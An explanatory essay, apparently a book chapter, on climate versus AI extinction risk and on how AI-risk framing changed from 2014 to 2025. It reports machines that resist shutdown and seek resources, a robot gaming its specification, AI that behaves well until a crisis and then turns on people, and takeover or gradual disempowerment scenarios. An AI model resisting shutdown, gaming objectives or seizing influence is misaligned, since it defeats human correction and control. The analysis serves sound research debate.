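People who still put AI first had two main replies. One was that slow, familiar dangers already had many people working on them, so extra effort would do more good elsewhere. *Good news on climate change*, a 2021 post on a forum for effective altruists, gives a hopeful version of this argument. Governments and companies had spent trillions of dollars on climate change, largely because of environmental activism, and the spending was beginning to work. The post argues that the same effort would greatly reduce the danger from pandemics too. On this account, climate change looked safer partly because people had worked on it, and the post does not show that they could safely stop.

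The other reply was that extinction is so much worse than other disasters that a small chance of it can outweigh a lesser disaster that is certain. The argument does not depend entirely on counting future generations. The World Health Organization estimated that climate change would cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050, from malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat, or about five million deaths over twenty years. A one in a thousand chance of killing all eight billion people now alive amounts to eight million expected deaths. The health estimate left out many effects of warming, and the one in a thousand is only an illustration, but the two totals are of similar size.

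Anyone who counts future generations will give extinction much higher priority. But the reply works only if AI has a real chance of causing extinction. Someone who agreed with Wagner and Weitzman about robots could accept everything Parfit wrote about extinction and still work on climate change.

### "Climate Endgame" and the falling odds of extreme warming

In 2022 Luke Kemp, the critic of techno-utopianism, and several climate scientists revived discussion of climate change's worst outcomes with a paper called "Climate Endgame". ÓhÉigeartaigh summarises their claim that these outcomes, including extinction, were "dangerously unexplored", and that warming might worsen other threats as well as do harm directly. They blamed the lack of research partly on the international targets of 1.5 and 2°C, which drew attention towards mild warming, and partly on climate scientists' fear of sounding alarmist.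 They asked the IPCC for a special report on catastrophic climate change, but the only special report in its current round of work is about cities.

Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that researchers should neither understate nor overstate catastrophic risks. They argued that climate research already relied too much on scenarios with implausibly high emissions. They also warned that fear of catastrophe can itself cause harm, as when predictions of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s encouraged governments to sterilise people by force. Kemp and his co-authors answered that the worst cases were plausible, neglected and safe to study. The critics had a good point about emissions, but ordinary warming might still set off wars or famines in a fragile world.

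By then, the evidence on extreme warming had become more reassuring. According to *Good news on climate change*, *Climate Shock* had put the chance of more than 6°C of warming at 11 per cent, but the chance on current policies was now "well below 1%". The post says this was partly because emissions looked likely to be lower. Renewable power and batteries had become much cheaper, many countries had strengthened their climate policies, and the huge growth in coal use assumed in the worst scenario now seemed very unlikely. The cost of solar power had fallen by 15 per cent a year in the 2010s, while none of nearly 3,000 projections had shown a fall of more than 6 per cent a year. The other reason was that the IPCC had narrowed its range for climate sensitivity, lowering the value with only a 5 per cent chance of being exceeded from 6 to 5°C.

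In the invented example above, cutting the chance of passing 6°C to 1 per cent would reduce the expected cost from 8.7 to about 3.6 per cent of world income, and the tail would account for only about a sixth of that lower cost. Weitzman's method would still be sound, but its result would be less alarming.

But the two estimates are not fully comparable. Wagner and Weitzman estimated how far temperatures would eventually rise, whereas the post assumes that emissions stop in 2100, though it acknowledges that they might continue or that countries might abandon their climate policies. Wagner also disputed the importance of the narrower range. In BloombergQuint's *Why Alarm Over Climate Change Is Not Alarmism*, he wrote that the assumptions in *Climate Shock* had been so conservative that they roughly matched that range already. If so, most of the improvement must come from lower emissions and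 the earlier cut-off.

Climate sensitivity remains in dispute. In 2018 one group of scientists put the chance that it exceeds 4.5°C at less than 1 per cent, but *Potentially large equilibrium climate sensitivity tail uncertainty* questioned whether anyone could be so confident. In 2025 James Hansen and colleagues argued for a value of about 4.5°C, well above the IPCC's best estimate of 3°C. The same year Gunnar Myhre and colleagues reported that climate models with low sensitivity did not match satellite measurements of how fast the Earth was gaining heat. That finding makes the mildest outcomes less likely but does not by itself make the most extreme ones more likely. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in late 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century.

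The argument has therefore moved from how hot the world might get to how well people would cope with 2 to 4°C of warming. In 2021, a commenter on *Good news on climate change* noticed that people who used to say 6°C would make the Earth uninhabitable now more often said civilisation was fragile enough to collapse at half that. The newer claim is harder to test because it depends on trade, politics and farming as much as on physics. It also makes the case for climate change as a threat more like the case for AI, since both rest largely on judgements about unprecedented events.

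### Did AI draw attention away from the climate?

Critics have long suspected that talk of extinction distracts people from existing harm. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites writers who think it draws attention from catastrophes that marginalised and indigenous peoples are living through, and Agar and Vilaça made a similar argument about people's limited capacity for worry. Critics could point to a one-sentence statement that many leading AI researchers and executives signed in 2023. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside "pandemics and nuclear war", and did not mention climate change.

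It is less clear that worry about one danger reduces worry about another. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested a closely related claim in a 2025 study. In three online experiments with 10,800 people, some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to human survival, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about survival made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Throughout the experiments, participants worried more about these harms than about catastrophe. The experiments did not cover climate change, and reading a few headlines differs from following years of news coverage.

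The Covid-19 pandemic was a more severe test of whether concern about one danger displaces concern about another. Darrick Evensen and colleagues questioned the same group of British people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, when the pandemic had killed tens of thousands of people in the country. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen. If a deadly pandemic did not reduce that concern, speculation about superintelligence probably would not either. But politicians and newspapers can deal with fewer subjects at once than the public can worry about, and neither study measured what they did.

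Governments could afford to address both threats. Wagner and Weitzman thought that governments should judge each catastrophe on its own merits, and would have to choose between them only if the total cost came close to exhausting their resources, which it did not. Shulman and Thornley's programme included at most $10 billion for AI over ten years. Even if all of it had come from climate budgets, it would have been no more than 1 per cent of the first trillion dollars that the world spent on the climate.

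People who had decided to work on human survival, and had one career or one donation to give, had to choose between AI and climate change. Effective altruists advised many of them to choose AI, so some talented people and private money probably moved away from climate work, as effective altruists intended. Whether that was a loss depends on whether they were right about AI.

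## How did the framing of AI risk change between 2014 and 2020?

In 2014 most people who heard that AI might wipe out humanity heard it from philosophers, physicists or businessmen. By 2020 many AI researchers treated safety as part of their own subject, and researchers at Cambridge and elsewhere had described dangers that did not require superintelligence. The older fear of a sudden takeover remained, and people who agree that AI could be catastrophic still disagree about that scenario.

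### A film, an article and a book

In May 2014, while a Hollywood film about a superintelligent machine was in cinemas, The Independent published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* by Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek. The four scientists warned that dismissing the idea of such machines as science fiction might be the worst mistake in history. They also discussed autonomous weapons and lost jobs. They wrote that the effects of AI would depend in the short term on who controlled it and in the long term on whether anyone could control it. They compared humanity to people who hear that a superior alien civilisation will arrive in a few decades and reply that they will leave the lights on. The comparison makes the neglect vivid, but people can decide not to build a superintelligence, whereas they could not stop the aliens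 from coming.

The article named four organisations doing serious research on the problem, including the Cambridge centre. According to the University of Cambridge (2014), Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were on that centre's advisory board, and Tegmark led another of the four. The article was therefore more an appeal by people close to the field than an endorsement from outside it.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. Though dense, it reached a New York Times bestseller list. In August Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) objected that none of the famous people raising the alarm, who by then included Bill Gates, seemed to have worked substantially on AI. AI researchers could ignore the subject as long as the public had that impression.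 The Future of Life Institute set out to involve them.

### The open letter of January 2015

The Future of Life Institute invited leading AI researchers to San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015 to meet economists, lawyers and people who studied catastrophic risks. Its *AI conference* (2015) records that no journalists were present and that nobody's remarks could be shared without permission, which were sensible precautions after the *Terminator* headlines of 2012.

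The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), dated 11 January, followed within days. It had more than 70 signatories, including the three founders of DeepMind and the three founders of the Cambridge centre. More than 11,000 people have now signed it.

The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is four paragraphs long. The signatories wrote that AI was progressing steadily and might help end disease and poverty, and that researchers should learn how to avoid "potential pitfalls". Their central demand was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not mention extinction, existential risk or superintelligence.

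Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, gave the details in a longer document that accompanied the letter. They divided the technical work into four problems:

- Verification: did I build the system right?
- Validity: did I build the right system?
- Security: can outsiders manipulate it?
- Control: if I built it wrong, can I still fix it?

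Their example of a validity problem is a robot vacuum cleaner that has to pick up as much dirt as possible. It can repeatedly empty its container onto the floor and pick up the same dirt again. The program does exactly what the designers specified, so the fault is in the specification. Bostrom's story of the machine that converts the solar system into a calculator involves the same mistake, but any engineer can recognise it in the vacuum cleaner without believing in superintelligence.

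Russell and colleagues then turned to the long term. They repeated Omohundro's and Bostrom's point that a machine with a task has reason to avoid shutdown and acquire resources, and they called for work on "corrigible" systems, which would let people switch them off or change their goals. They mentioned a threat to humanity as a whole only near the end, in a quotation from a Stanford study. Just before that, they quoted a panel of AI scientists that reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion but still wanted more research.

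AI researchers could sign the letter because it did not commit them to a particular date or probability for human-level AI. Russell and colleagues, like Rees, compared the research to house insurance, so the chance of human-level AI only had to be more than negligible to justify it. The letter was also easy to sign because it praised the field's achievements and called for more research.

For the same reason, the signatures are poor evidence of what researchers believed about extinction. Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni, two of the best-known critics of the warnings, both signed. The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers is a better guide, although only about a fifth of those invited took part. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median respondent gave AI a 5 per cent chance of having an extremely bad effect overall. Nearly half wanted more safety research,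 while 11 per cent thought the field gave safety too much priority.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the most famous sceptical reply. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from early 2015, he compared work on evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars. He said the problem might arise in hundreds or thousands of years, but was so far away that he did not know how to do anything useful about it. He was more worried about jobs. He also pointed out that translation programs had read far more text than anyone could in a lifetime and still translated worse than people, and concluded that human learning must work very differently. He later complained in *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat* that fear of killer AI was leading policymakers to waste resources on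 "a phantom".

Russell replied, in slides that the Future of Life Institute (2017) put online, that the situation was more like spending billions on moving humanity to Mars "with no plan for what to breathe". He also asked when people should start to worry about an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2066. These are good answers to the claim that the problem was too distant, since companies were already paying for progress towards general AI, but they do not address Ng's other point, that nobody knew what work would be useful.

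Some of the early research concerned mathematical proofs about machines that rewrite themselves and has played little part in training today's language models. But Russell and colleagues had also recommended work on machines that learn what people value. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained programs by asking people which of two short video clips they preferred. Companies later used a version of this method to turn language models into helpful assistants. The method made the models better behaved and much easier to sell, so it probably sped up the race to build them.

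Ng's example of translation soon went out of date, because programs trained on even more text became much better translators. But in the same answer where he dismissed the phantom, he correctly identified learning from unlabelled data as a promising direction. Language models do most of their learning that way.

Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought the warnings confused intelligence with autonomy. A program can be very good at a task without choosing its own aims. That was a fair description of the programs of 2015, but it is a much poorer description of the more autonomous systems companies have built since.

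Etzioni also surveyed experts. In March 2016, 193 fellows of the main American association for AI were asked one question on his behalf: when would people achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defined it? Eighty replied, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. None expected it within 10 years, 6 expected it in 10 to 25 years, 54 expected it in more than 25 years, and 20 said never. Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

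In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied that the survey had not asked about threats. Russell had taken part and chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted him among the unworried. They said Etzioni could equally have reported that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. They also rejected the complaint that such warnings ignored AI's benefits, comparing it to accusing engineers who study reactor meltdowns of ignoring cheap electricity.

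Their own statistic was also weak. They wrote that more than half of the most cited AI researchers in Bostrom's survey saw at least a 15 per cent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Only 29 people in that group had replied, so the claim rests on about 15 people, and a "bad" outcome could fall far short of extinction. Etzioni accepted that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work and apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he did not withdraw his conclusion.

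### From a warning to a research subject

Musk's $10 million, which came a few days after the open letter, gave researchers a practical reason to take an interest. About 300 groups had applied for grants by the end of March 2015, according to Slashdot's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*. In July the Future of Life Institute chose 37 projects to fund.

The following year Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with four colleagues. They described accidents that an ordinary cleaning robot might cause, such as knocking over a vase because nobody had told it not to. They argued that researchers could study such accidents without discussing extreme scenarios. A student could now write a normal machine-learning paper about safety without mentioning extinction. This attracted many more people to safety research, but it became harder to tell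 how much of their work would help with a superintelligence.

Cambridge gained a second centre in 2016, when the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened with Huw Price as academic director and £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research. The centre studied only AI, including how algorithms work and how AI affects democracy. In *We need the best of human intelligence*, Price (2016) welcomed work on safety and jobs but thought the people doing it should also consider the distant future. He borrowed a comparison from Tallinn, in which humanity sets off into space in a fleet of giant ships. The passengers need safe ships and enough food, but somebody must also work out where the fleet is going.

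Researchers soon became more willing to mention extinction. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held another conference, at Asilomar in California, and published 23 principles for AI. Under one principle, efforts against "catastrophic or existential risks" should match their expected impact. Nearly 1,800 AI and robotics researchers signed the principles. Governments were slower to respond. A US government report had concluded in October 2016 that concerns about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy.

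In January 2020 Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) treated Russell's book *Human Compatible* as proof that top scientists now thought AI safety was worth writing books about. Russell had been saying much the same since 2014, so the book is better evidence that the subject had become respectable than that he had changed his mind. Later that year Andrew Critch and David Krueger put human survival in the title of a technical research agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). It presented many of its proposals as ways to pursue the priorities of 2015. It also considered AI systems that serve several groups of people with different interests, a case that an earlier agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had left out.

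### Misuse, races and fragile systems

Bostrom's book was mostly about machines that pursue the wrong goal. In February 2018 Miles Brundage of the Oxford institute, Shahar Avin of the Cambridge centre and 24 others published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which was about people who use AI to do harm. It covered attacks on computers, physical attacks and political manipulation over about the next five years. For example, a criminal can write only a few convincing personal emails to victims a day, but a program could write thousands.

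Much of this has happened. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations. Giving machines the right goals is only part of the answer to such attacks, because a machine that always obeys its user will also obey a criminal. But most of the harm described in 2018 was far smaller than extinction.

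Competition between developers was another danger that did not require a hostile AI. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considered both a real race to build AI and the effects of just talking about one. In a race, companies and countries have a reason to cut corners on safety, because whoever runs more tests may fall behind.

An invented example shows how much hurrying could matter. Suppose that five companies are each building a powerful system, and that a careful company has a 2 per cent chance of a disastrous accident and a hurried one 10 per cent. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is:

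all careful: 1 − 0.98^5 = 10 per cent

all hurried: 1 − 0.9^5 = 41 per cent

A company that slows down alone reduces the total only to about 36 per cent, and it may lose its customers. The five together could remove most of the danger, but each needs to know that the others will slow down too.

Talk of a race can also start one. In the late 1950s American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. It was behind, but the warnings helped justify a large American build-up. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted AI researchers to describe their work in ways that encouraged cooperation. They had little success. Company leaders and politicians now routinely cite competition with China as a reason to build AI faster.

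*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) was the broadest of the Cambridge papers and covered catastrophes of every kind. The team included a philosopher of science, a disaster lawyer, a geneticist, two specialists in ecology and conservation, and Martin Rees. They asked three questions about any possible catastrophe instead of listing causes such as AI or asteroids. The questions were which systems that people depend on it would damage, how the damage would spread around the world, and why people would fail to prevent or limit it.

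The systems range from physical ones, such as a bearable temperature, through cells, bodies and ecosystems, to social and technical ones, such as food supply and health care. Damage may spread by natural means such as wind, through human-built networks, or through things that copy themselves, such as viruses and malware. The failures may occur in individuals, in dealings between people, in institutions, or in the wider arrangements between institutions and countries.

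AI can be put through this classification in more than one way. Suppose that electricity companies in many countries use the same AI system to run their grids, and a faulty update shuts the grids down for months. The table compares this invented accident with the older fear of a superintelligence:

| | Faulty grid software | Superintelligence with a bad goal |
|---|---|---|
| Systems damaged | Electricity, then water, food and hospitals | Possibly all of them, including the air |
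| Route of spread | One update reaches many countries | The machine copies itself and builds what it needs |
| Failures to prevent harm | Hurried tests, no manual controls, no shared warning system | Nobody detects the bad goal, and no institution can stop the machine |

For the grid accident, each row suggests a precaution. Countries could avoid depending on the same software, hospitals could keep generators and fuel, and companies could train staff to run the grid by hand. None of these precautions requires progress in research on machines' goals. The classification is less helpful with a superintelligence, which could choose which systems to attack and look for ways around each defence. The classification also gives no probabilities, so it cannot show which of the two cases deserves more money.

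### Near-term and long-term risks

After 2015, people who studied AI's dangers often identified with one of two camps. AI ethics researchers mostly studied harm that was already happening, such as biased software and the loss of privacy, while AI safety researchers mostly studied the dangers of more capable future machines. Each camp suspected the other of drawing attention away from more important problems.

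Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019 that near-term and long-term problems were connected. For example, methods for explaining a program's decisions may help someone refused a bank loan, and may later help inspectors examine a much more powerful system. In 2020 Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone pointed out that the terms "near-term" and "long-term" mixed up how advanced the technology is, when its effects occur, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. An existing program might permanently damage a democracy, which would make it a near-term technology with a long-term effect.

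Researchers must still choose between projects despite such connections. A method that stops one program from discriminating against job applicants may not stop another from deliberately deceiving its testers, and a researcher can work on only one of these problems in a given year.

### Three waves?

Beard and Torres treat the broader framing of AI risk as part of a change in the whole field, and they divide the field's history into three waves. The first began with Bostrom's 2002 paper and was concerned with anything that might prevent a utopian technological future. The second grew out of effective altruism after 2009. Many of its members gave priority to controlling AI, partly because so few people were working on it. The third brought in specialists on disasters, the environment and public policy, who studied what makes societies vulnerable. Beard and Torres place the classification by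 Avin and colleagues in the third wave, along with research on the malicious use of AI and Kuhlemann's criticism of "sexy" risks.

Beard and Torres warn that many researchers moved between the waves and that the later waves did not replace the earlier ones. Even so, their scheme fits the AI literature poorly. The Singularity Institute dates from 2000, two years before the paper that supposedly began the first wave, although Beard and Torres give its founding as 2005. The 2015 open letter does not clearly belong to any wave, since its leading signatories were computer scientists who appealed to professional duty. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* has a third-wave subject, but much of it came from Bostrom's own institute. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey had also described a gradual loss of control through competition, though it began as a report for the Machine Intelligence Research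 Institute, where most people feared a sudden takeover.

Beard (2023), in *Afterword*, characterises the second wave mainly by its weaker shared assumptions and its aim of reaching a wider audience, with less emphasis on effective altruism, and notes that other historians see the field differently. Thomas Moynihan's *X-Risk* (2020) traces the idea of human extinction back to the Enlightenment, which makes concern about AI a late development in a much longer history.

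In a more hostile history published in 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, by then one of the field's fiercest critics, argued that the drive to build AGI grew out of a group of related ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism, with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. This helps explain some founders and funders of AI companies, who had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but much less about Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who spent decades building neural networks before they began to warn about extinction.

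### Sudden takeover or gradual loss

Christiano's 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like* described a gradual catastrophe and a sudden one. In the gradual one, machines become very good at improving whatever people can measure, such as reported profits or reported crime, while real well-being and safety fall behind. People slowly lose the ability to change course, without any single moment of defeat. In the sudden one, some machines have learned to seek influence because it helped them perform well in training. They behave well until a war or some other crisis, when many of them fail or turn on people at once.

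Public statements rarely distinguished between the two. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, citing dangers that ranged from propaganda to a loss of control over civilisation. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released the one-sentence statement on extinction. Hinton, Bengio and Demis Hassabis signed it, as they had the 2015 letter. LeCun, who had also signed that letter, rejected the new warning.

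The 2015 letter won wide support by not mentioning human extinction. The 2023 statement warned of extinction but did not specify how AI might cause it, so people worried about a rogue AI could sign it alongside people worried about terrorists using AI to design pathogens.

Critics attacked the idea of a rogue machine in particular. MINT Lab's *Response to Statement on Existential Risk* summarises an essay by Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who argued that the danger came from the people in a position to control AI, and that the best protection was to work on the better-understood risks of actual systems. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google had signed the 2015 letter, but in a 2023 article for Noema he and three colleagues called extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, partly because such a machine would face so many physical limits. These are reasonable grounds for a low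 estimate. But Lazar, Howard and Narayanan's argument assumes that people can control AI, which Hinton and Bengio doubted.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave the starkest version of the sudden account in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren't telling us* (2025) reports that they want a worldwide ban on all frontier AI research, enforced like the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons.

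Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and colleagues had published a detailed version of the gradual account, *Gradual Disempowerment*, in January of that year. They argued that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI could fill those roles, this reason would weaken, and people could lose their influence without any machine rebelling. Some governments funded by oil revenue already need little from their citizens and give them little say. In Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Krueger describes how competition keeps everyone producing more, even when it makes few people happier.

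The gradual account explains a loss of power better than it explains extinction. People with no influence might still live comfortably, as pets do, or the machines and their owners might slowly take the land and energy that people need. Under Bostrom's definition, a permanent loss of control could be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. A gradual loss of control would also require different remedies from a takeover. Perfectly obedient machines would prevent the takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, but they could worsen the gradual loss of power that Krueger describes by replacing people more quickly.

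Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected neither outcome. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, they argued that businesses and public services take decades to absorb a new technology, which leaves time to adapt. Their argument is strongest for hospitals and courts, where rules and habits slow adoption, and weaker for software companies, which have handed much of their programming to AI within a few years.

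The Future of Life Institute has campaigned on both the sudden and the gradual accounts of AI risk. Its 2025 statement, with more than 134,000 signatures, calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Its *Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 warns against replacing people in more and more roles and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. The two campaigns complement each other because a country that had already handed its power stations, factories and weapons to AI would be much easier for a machine to take over.
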